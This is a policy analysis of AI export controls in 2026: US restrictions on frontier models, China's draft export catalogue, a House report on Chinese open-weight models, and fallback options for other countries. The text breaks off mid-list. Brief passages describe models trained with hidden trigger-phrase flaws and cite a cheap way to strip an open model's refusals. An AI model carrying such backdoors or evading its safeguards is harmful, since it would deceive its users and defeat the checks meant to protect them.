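The government has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. The case for keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret seems weaker. If the criteria were published, a bank in Frankfurt, for example, could use them to improve its security and apply to become a partner.

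### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document asks for four layers of checks on each company, some by outside evaluators and some by independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

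The accord's reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves, not who may use their models, so they neither give foreign customers a right to access nor create a new barrier. The follow-up has had the same focus. On December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

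Congress is considering three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their main powers would affect foreign customers only indirectly:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. If the regulator used the bill's power to block a model, foreigners would lose it along with Americans.
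- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Foreign customers would have to wait for the same decision as American ones. It would also turn the kind of approval that the White House denies giving into a legal requirement.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. This would affect which models exist and when, for customers everywhere. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

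None of these powers depends on a customer's country. A regulator that can block a model altogether might threaten to do so unless the developer excludes certain countries, much as the administration got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 without a formal order. The Remote Access Security Act is still the bill that deals directly with foreign users.

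## China's draft export controls and US moves against Chinese models

China, like the United States, wants to control exports of its AI. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies cannot freely export. Five weeks later, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure.

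### Announcement No. 48

*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, sets out China's draft export controls. It covers 40 technologies, including 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology took comments until November 15 and set no date for a final version, which may differ from the draft.

The draft would add 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances and may export restricted ones only under certain conditions. The main condition is a licence, according to China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025). For any technology outside the catalogue, a company only has to register the contract.

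Whether the draft would prohibit or restrict exports of a large model depends partly on the model's training data. The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", a category in Chinese law for data that bears on national security or the foundations of the economy. They would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", which is one level less sensitive. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, lists the main entries.

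For other AI, the category depends on what the technology does. The prohibited list would include AI that generates malicious code and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only an export licence. The dispute over Fable 5, which wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, suggests that officials may find it hard to distinguish AI that finds flaws from AI that generates malicious code. The draft would also restrict designs for advanced chips and the technology for running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips, though companies could still export the finished chips.

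One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The rule also covers exports that had already begun. It applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can require registration in other cases by sending a notice. Companies must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Registration is not a licence, so a company can apparently go ahead once it has registered, but the government learns of the export beforehand and has time to use its other powers.

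### Three tests for a large model

Under the draft, a large model's core technology needs an export licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It is among the most capable in the world, which Rong gives as the top ten.

The first threshold is the same as in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The second test catches models that the first would miss. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per weight for each token, but many models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and only those count. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, or 5.5 per cent. A model with two trillion weights in the same proportion would use 110 billion, so to reach 10²⁶ operations it would have to train on

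10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 150 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. The size test would cover such a model however little training it had.

The ranking test has no fixed threshold. A model can drop out of the top ten because competitors release better ones, so a company might need a licence in March for a model that it could export freely by September. Whether a model needs a licence also depends on which ranking officials use.

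Rong applies the tests to several Chinese models:

| Model | Weights | Test it meets | Are the weights public? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Published version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes | Published version exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence needed to transfer the model abroad |

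The draft would not cover Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it exempts technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption seems to cover only what the developer has published. If Moonshot has kept some of its training methods private, it might need a licence to sell them to a foreign company.

Future open models would be treated slightly differently. A company that wants to open-source a restricted AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, which lets it export more or less as soon as it files, according to the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Moonshot could therefore publish a successor to Kimi K3 with little delay, but it would have to file first. Automatic licensing is for restricted technologies, so it presumably would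 not help a developer that had trained its model on core data.

### Using a model and receiving a copy

The ministry's spokesperson said the general test for AI companies doing business abroad is whether restricted technology leaves China. Under this test, the controls don't cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through an API, app, website or online software service, or running a lightweight version on a customer's own device. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* gives the same account of the rules in English.

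The US letter of June 2026 treated use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very differently:

| What happens | China's draft, for a restricted model | US letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user in Paris sends a prompt | No control | Licence |
| A foreign student in the developer's own country sends a prompt | Apparently no control, since nothing leaves the country | Licence |
| The developer puts the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence | Licence |
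| The developer installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Licence | Licence |

China's draft is much closer to the AI Diffusion Rule, which also controlled the weights of closed models but did not restrict hosted use. The draft avoids the legal dispute over whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. It is also far less disruptive for foreign customers, since a Brazilian company, for example, could keep using ERNIE 5.0 over the internet.

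But the draft makes it harder for foreign customers to run a closed model on their own servers. The Brazilian company might prefer to run ERNIE that way so that Baidu couldn't read its data or cut it off. Baidu would need a licence for that, but not to keep selling access from its own machines. The draft therefore favours sales that leave the customer dependent on a Chinese supplier. There is also a security reason to favour such sales, since a developer that keeps the weights can still detect and stop misuse. The draft's lenient treatment of open-source releases suggests that dependence isn't the aim, because those customers need nothing further from the developer.

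### Beijing's reasons and the Manus sale

The ministry's main justification is security. According to Xie and Huang, it fears that AI built to generate malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence companies or government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it. It describes the revision as a routine update that targets no particular country. However, it also offers China's partners an advantage by promising easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the organization as a Shanghai-based body with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy.

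The security reason is convincing for malicious code but doesn't explain the solar entries, which include methods for making perovskite panels, a promising design in which Chinese companies lead. In its 2025 statement on the catalogue, the commerce ministry said the purpose was to protect economic security and development interests. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan also argues that the list protects the country's economic and technological rights. Cui accuses unnamed countries of restricting China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and says the catalogue can stop advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. AI and solar manufacturing therefore share a list because Chinese officials consider both valuable, and only some of the entries are obviously dangerous.

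The fear of losing technology came from the recent case of Manus, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks and became famous in spring 2025. Its developer moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong reports that several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the Chinese government office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

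Rong says the case pushed China towards formal controls on AI exports. The Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank, had criticised such moves as "bath-style" expansion, in which a company washes off its Chinese origins before selling itself to a foreign buyer. Like Anthropic's ownership rule, Beijing's approach is based on a company's connection with China, even if the company is registered in Singapore.

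The government stopped the sale with an investment law, so it evidently did not need the export catalogue. The draft would let it act earlier. If its agent meets one of the technical thresholds, a company in the same position now has to register before it passes control of a listed technology to a foreigner, and under the final rules it would need a licence. One threshold covers agents that can split a job into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the work and 90 per cent success on the steps. Others cover agents that choose among at least 200 tools or coordinate at least 60 agents. Without knowing how Manus scores, it is impossible to tell whether the draft would have covered its sale.

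### Whether China will close its open models

Two foreign analysts, Cheung and Wang (2026), had predicted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China would let companies release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. The draft closely matches the last part of this prediction, since it would prohibit exports of models trained on core data. It matches the second part less well, because an automatic licence involves little review.

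Two weeks before the draft appeared, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argued that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The draft does not confirm this, since most developers could still publish, and Xie and Huang report that the ministry wants to encourage open-source work. But if developers have to file before they publish a large model, officials could later slow or refuse approvals without designing a new system.

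Beijing has reasons to hold back. Cheung and Wang see open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power, partly because open weights give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. Asia Society reports that the heads of Chinese laboratories had felt no government pressure to close their models, even though the press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict exports. Rong instead reads the list as something China can bargain with in international talks on AI. If so, officials might find a control they could tighten later more useful than one already at full strength.

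### The House chairs' report

While China considers how freely to export its models, some American politicians want to reduce their use in the United States. In July 2026, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) described reports that the US government hoped to limit companies' use of Chinese models, which many had adopted to save money. On November 20, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino announced the results of a congressional investigation, begun in April, into three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

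Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food-delivery company DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs per family. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot, which the public learned only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

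In their foreword, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese AI models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. They recall that Congress was warned about the equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that AI could be harder to replace, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

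The Anysphere case supports the point about hidden origins, but the DoorDash evidence is less alarming. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the slowest to replace, part of a larger system, would take up to six months. That is a nuisance, but well short of the years and billions required to replace Huawei's equipment. Dependence could still grow. Bot Mutiny cites the chairs' figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, though downloads measure interest in a model, not how many products rely on it.

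The chairs also point to military use and hacking. IANS describes a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training centre that required DeepSeek's model. In South Korea, someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs also cite an estimate that spending about $4,400 could cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest open model refused requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. These dangers are serious, but they come from armies and criminals who use the models, and a hacker could still download the same weights if DoorDash gave up all 25 families.

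Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations. The main ones would:

- create a programme to build American open-weight models
- set a standard for tracing where models come from, along with an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models are inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
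- have Chinese models evaluated systematically.

Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover the government's own systems, with a narrow waiver process. None of these measures is a general ban on private use, so Airbnb could apparently keep using Qwen for customer support.

The first recommendation addresses why companies choose Chinese models. The chairs concede that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American one ranked tenth in the comparison the chairs used, behind six Chinese models. Congress was already working on a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) described in September.

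### Bans already in force

Governments had started to ban Chinese AI well before the House investigation, and most of the early bans were aimed at DeepSeek's app. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data because it had not properly explained how it used the data. Within days, Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government use, and Texas barred it from state-issued devices. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek made changes. The defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 also required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

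These measures are easier to justify than a ban on downloaded weights. DeepSeek's app sends users' text to the developer's servers in China, and an official could paste a confidential document into it. South Korea's decision also shows that a regulator can treat a Chinese app as a privacy problem, set conditions and let it return, whereas a company banned only for its nationality has no problem it can fix.

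### Weights that do not report to their maker

The main objection to the House chairs' proposals is that a downloaded model doesn't send data back to its developer. If Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba does not receive the guests' messages. IANS reports that the committees agree that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk to users' data. Alibaba also can't switch off or change Airbnb's copy. A hosted American model gives the customer less protection in those respects.

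Other risks remain. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, divides the threat from Chinese models into four kinds, which depend to very different degrees on where the model runs:

| Threat | Chinese app or hosted service | Downloaded weights on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | The provider receives what users type | The developer receives nothing unless other software sends it |
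| Hidden flaws from training | Possible, and the provider can change the model | Possible, but users can test a fixed copy |
| Help for hackers and other attackers | The provider can refuse or close accounts | Nobody can withdraw the model |
| Harm to American AI companies | Customers pay a Chinese competitor | Customers may pay no one, so American companies still lose sales |

Hidden flaws are the strongest reason to worry about a downloaded model. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, which ordinary tests might never include. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairs cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This could be an accidental effect of training them to follow Chinese censorship rules, but insecure code is dangerous whatever the cause. The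 risk depends heavily on how a model is used, and matters much more for Cursor, whose customers use its models to write software, than for an Airbnb system that summarises telephone calls.

A company can also restrict a model it doesn't fully trust by blocking its internet access, having people or other programs check its code, and keeping it away from passwords. These precautions are weaker for an agent, which needs access to other systems to be useful. The chairs therefore have a better case for a ban in power stations or defence work, where a single hidden flaw could do great damage, than in ordinary customer service.

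CNAS (2026) argued in August against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommends gathering better evidence so that government and industry can manage the risks, and favours direct action to weaken Chinese developers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, so it gains if more companies run them. American developers who sell closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones. War on the Rocks warns the United States, in its response, against copying China's protectionism.

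Any rule based on a model's origin would also have to define origin. Anysphere built Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's model, and sells it as its own product. A bill of materials could list Moonshot and leave the judgement to the buyer, but a ban would have to specify how much further training, if any, turns a Chinese model into an American one.

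## What countries without frontier developers can do

Governments outside the United States and China cannot decide which frontier models those two countries export, but they can prepare to lose access. Many promised to do so after June 12, 2026, when the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off both allies and rivals. At first, they mostly criticized the order, committed little money and passed no new laws.

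### Statements, money and law

Allied leaders drew similar lessons. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes French President Emmanuel Macron's warning that "we won't buy any models" that someone could switch off overnight. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney thought nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". British armed forces minister Al Carns argued that Britain needed its own cutting-edge tools, according to Tom's Hardware. MEXC reports that European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

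Some European politicians saw the order as an act of hostility. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagrees. It notes that Americans lost access to the models too, and argues that the order covered all foreigners probably because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This explanation is plausible, but foreign users, such as a hospital in Lyon, would have lost access whatever the motive.

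Diplomacy achieved little at first. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave the request "zero chance". At the G7 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. By June 25 the US government had assured India that its access would continue, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). But the first list of trusted partners, a day later, included only US institutions, so the assurance evidently did not mean immediate access to Mythos 5.

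France announced the clearest new spending. Landauro's *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* reports that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised €655 million for AI and a shared chatbot for state services. Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* adds that the money will last until 2030 and that the French developer Mistral will supply the chatbot's model. Lecornu also said that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace data-analysis software from the American company Palantir with a French product. But the agency had renewed its Palantir contract months earlier, and the change will probably take several years.

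France's €655 million programme (about $760 million) would cover less than three weeks of the rent Anthropic agreed to pay a single competitor for computing power. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the rent is $1.25 billion a month.

Most of the other reported responses were proposals or older projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes calls in India for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion, but the government had not committed the money. The government had chosen 12 companies to build Indian models before the order, according to Outlook Business. In July, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported one practical change, which was that India's IT ministry was building its own means of testing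 critical software instead of waiting for Mythos 5. In Brazil, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen two days after the order, according to Lawfare. The city must have started work on the model earlier, because two days is too short to build one.

The European Union was already preparing a law on cloud computing and AI before June, but AI Frontiers reports repeated delays.

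### Five options

The table compares the main options. Most of the costs are Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates, which they describe as rough orders of magnitude.

| Option | Approximate cost | What it protects against | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantee | Little money, but political concessions | Sudden loss of the best models | The supplier's government breaks its promise |
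| Domestic servers | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign hosting service | No replacement chips, or no good model to run |
| Open-weight model | Servers, plus a few million dollars to adapt the model | Withdrawal of a hosted model | Developers stop publishing good new versions |
| Shared regional development | Billions of euros | Costs too high for one country | Delays, or disputes between members |
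| National frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | Dependence on foreign developers | The model falls behind the frontier |

### Guarantees of access and the Manchester Compact

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing agreements like those that secure supplies of energy and weapons. The supplier's government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. This is the cheapest way to keep using the frontier models themselves, but it requires political concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI partnership.

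The supplier is most likely to break such a promise in a crisis, when the customer needs it most. A promise from Washington also doesn't oblige a private developer to serve anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute to test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing Mythos 5 and did not have the newer version. A useful guarantee would therefore have to cover future models and include the developers.

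Britain has proposed a broader international agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham, who became prime minister after the order, called on countries on November 30 to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants a G20 deal in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the main terms of the proposed Manchester Compact: people must be able to intervene in AI systems, developers would report incidents, and outsiders would check safety.

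None of those terms would secure access. A principle of human control does not determine which country's officials may stop an AI system, and the June order was itself a case of humans stopping one. The compact could still help indirectly, because agreed safety checks might make it harder to restrict a model on weak evidence. The United States and China are both G20 members, so Britain could also use the talks to ask for notice before either withdraws a model from other countries.

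### Models on domestic servers

A server's location does not protect its users if a foreign company controls the model. In June, businesses that used Fable 5 through a cloud company lost access along with everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic. To be safe from a similar order, a country needs to hold a copy of the model's weights and control the machines that run the model.

This is affordable. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3:

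64 × $30,000 to $50,000 ≈ $1.9 million to $3.2 million

For $100 million, a government could therefore buy 31 to 52 such systems, before paying for electricity and staff. That might be enough for sensitive work in ministries, hospitals and power companies, but probably not for a whole economy.

National data centres would still run on foreign chips, and CNAS concluded that they mostly move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. That is still an improvement, because a ban on chips takes effect much more slowly than the loss of a hosted model.

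### How good the open-weight fallback is

A country that cannot get a closed model's weights can run an open-weight model instead. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and, according to Lawfare, advertised it as AI without borders. How much a country would lose by switching depends on the task. The best independent evidence is about hacking, a skill that defenders also use to find flaws in their own systems.

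In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One is ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

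The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, and each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

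One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network was also the same undefended one as in AISI's earlier tests, with a route through it built in deliberately and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

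The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer of a closed model might get less help with security work than the results suggest, because the provider blocks many such requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap between open and closed models may therefore be smaller than the measured one for a security team that cannot join a programme like Project Glasswing.

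AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which predates the British institute's work on Kimi K3, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released three months after those two models, had not caught up with the best closed models.

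Open-weight models have improved since then, and one of the strongest is now European. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, on 4,000 Nvidia chips over about two months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral published the weights in late October after further training.

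Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51 per cent on an index of defensive security work, which includes finding and fixing flaws, while Kimi K3 scored 41. Two other open models did better, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 57 per cent and MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56. Large 4 led the open models on one programming test, with 19.7 per cent against DeepSeek's 19.3. But in blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts.

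Mistral chose which results to publish, and they come from different tests than the institutes used, so they cannot show how far Large 4 would get in the simulated network. They do suggest that a European government can now get a strong open model without choosing a Chinese one.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Export controls work by stopping goods at a border or a seller's warehouse and by tracking them. R Street, a Washington think tank, notes that officials monitor physical products by serial number. A file of model weights has no serial number that survives copying. An order to the developer therefore doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can pass it on or train away its safeguards.

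A government can still stop a developer from publishing a model, order websites under its jurisdiction to remove the file, restrict chips or forbid companies to use the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. According to Just Security, controls on chipmaking equipment can still delay a rival, but controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

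Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a download site or a foreign hosting service. They should also check the licence. GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence, but Kimi K3 has a custom one, according to TechInformed, and Franzen reports that Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4. A developer could sue a user who broke such a licence.

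### Building models together or alone

The cost of repeating an old achievement falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a training run costs $1 billion today, matching its result two years later would cost

$1 billion × 2^(−24/8) = $125 million

Cheaper hardware would reduce this cost further. A country can afford to follow the frontier at a distance, but keeping level with it is getting more expensive. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, the leaders' own run would by then cost $4 billion to $12 billion.

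Large 4 is an example of following at a distance. Buying 4,000 chips at the prices above would cost $120 million to $200 million, though Mistral's newer chips may be more expensive. Mistral also has about 300 people on its science team and had built several large models before this one. A country starting from nothing would need time to gain that experience. Money alone may not be enough. AI Frontiers notes that Meta was spending $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still did not match OpenAI or Anthropic.

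Countries can share these costs. AI Frontiers suggests a joint project like the Eurofighter, the combat aircraft that several European governments developed and bought together. The members would have to agree on who pays, where to put the data centres and who gets priority in an emergency. A member could also lose access in a dispute with its partners, although it would have more influence over them than over the US government.

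According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five AI "gigafactories" under European-led consortia. These would be large computing centres with about 100,000 imported chips each. AI Frontiers reported in June that the EU had scaled down its plans for the centres.

Five centres of that size would have about 500,000 chips between them. SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 at a single American site, Colossus 2, and plans to reach a million there. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

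The gigafactories would let Europeans run Large 4 or another open model on a large scale, and train successors to it, if the United States kept selling them chips. That would make a repeat of June much less harmful, though it would not give Europe a right to use any American model. Whether the gigafactories would also make a repeat less likely depends on how much American developers come to need them.

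### Layers of protection, and mutual dependence

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several options. Each important organisation would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from both the United States and China, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback on servers in its own country. The organisation would regularly practise switching to the fallback, so that if its suppliers suddenly withdrew access, it would have a weaker model instead of none. Governments would negotiate guarantees, train people to test and operate models, and pool money for larger projects.

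These layers can conflict. The US government may demand limits on Chinese technology in return for a guarantee, as it did with the United Arab Emirates, and a country that agrees could lose its second supplier. Mistral's Large 4 makes this less of a problem, though European customers will also depend on Mistral continuing to publish good models.

The strategy also leaves less money for ordinary security. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think that for a country with limited resources, a pound spent fixing these almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent training a model.

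AI Frontiers argues instead for leverage through mutual dependence. American developers need foreign revenue and chips made with Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese technology, and they are short of computing power. If Europe hosted more of their data centres, they would lose more from an order that cut Europe off, and would lobby harder against it. Such leverage may be more achievable than self-sufficiency, which even the United States does not have.

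But most of these dependencies already existed in June, and the US government still issued the order. If the Netherlands retaliated by stopping sales of ASML's machines, it would also hurt a leading Dutch company and the countries that make everyone's chips. Data centres in Europe would give European governments more influence over American developers, but those developers would still have to obey an order from Washington. Mutual dependence probably does more to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one. AI Frontiers correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order also covered foreign employees whom American developers needed.

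### The satellite-navigation precedent

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite-navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Even American allies paid for their own system because Washington might one day deny them GPS.

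The comparison with Galileo is persuasive about motives. Allies have an even stronger reason to act on AI, because the United States has actually cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski add that promises about AI are harder to believe because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders as well as governments. But European governments backed Galileo partly because it brought work to their space companies, not only because they feared losing access. AI programmes have similar commercial supporters, so a government's spending on them doesn't reflect only its distrust of Washington.

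The comparison is a weaker guide to what countries can build. A navigation system's task barely changes, so Europe's Galileo began service in 2016, decades later than GPS, and was still a useful alternative. A frontier model that arrived 16 months late would already be well behind. But a country can download a strong open-weight model and pay only for the servers to run it, which is impossible with a satellite network. Given the precedent, more countries will likely pay for alternatives to American AI, but most of those alternatives will probably be adapted open-weight models a few months behind the frontier.

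## Are the restrictions principled or strategic?

Critics often call access restrictions "strategic", a word that can cover at least three motives. A government or company may want to prevent harm, for example by keeping a hacking tool from criminals. It may want national advantage, which means keeping another country's economy or armed forces behind its own country's, even if the other country would never misuse the model. Or it may want commercial advantage over other companies.

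### How one restriction can serve three motives

When Anthropic refuses to serve a large Chinese AI developer, it closes a possible route for espionage, slows China's progress and protects its own sales. Any of these motives would justify the refusal, so the refusal is weak evidence of which one mattered. Decisions about customers for whom the motives conflict are better evidence. Suppose three organisations want to use Claude: a hospital in Toronto, a Chinese-owned hotel chain, and an American start-up that plans to train a competing model on Claude's answers.

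- A supplier that cared only about preventing harm would probably serve all three.
- A supplier that wanted national advantage would serve the hospital and the start-up, but might refuse the hotel chain.
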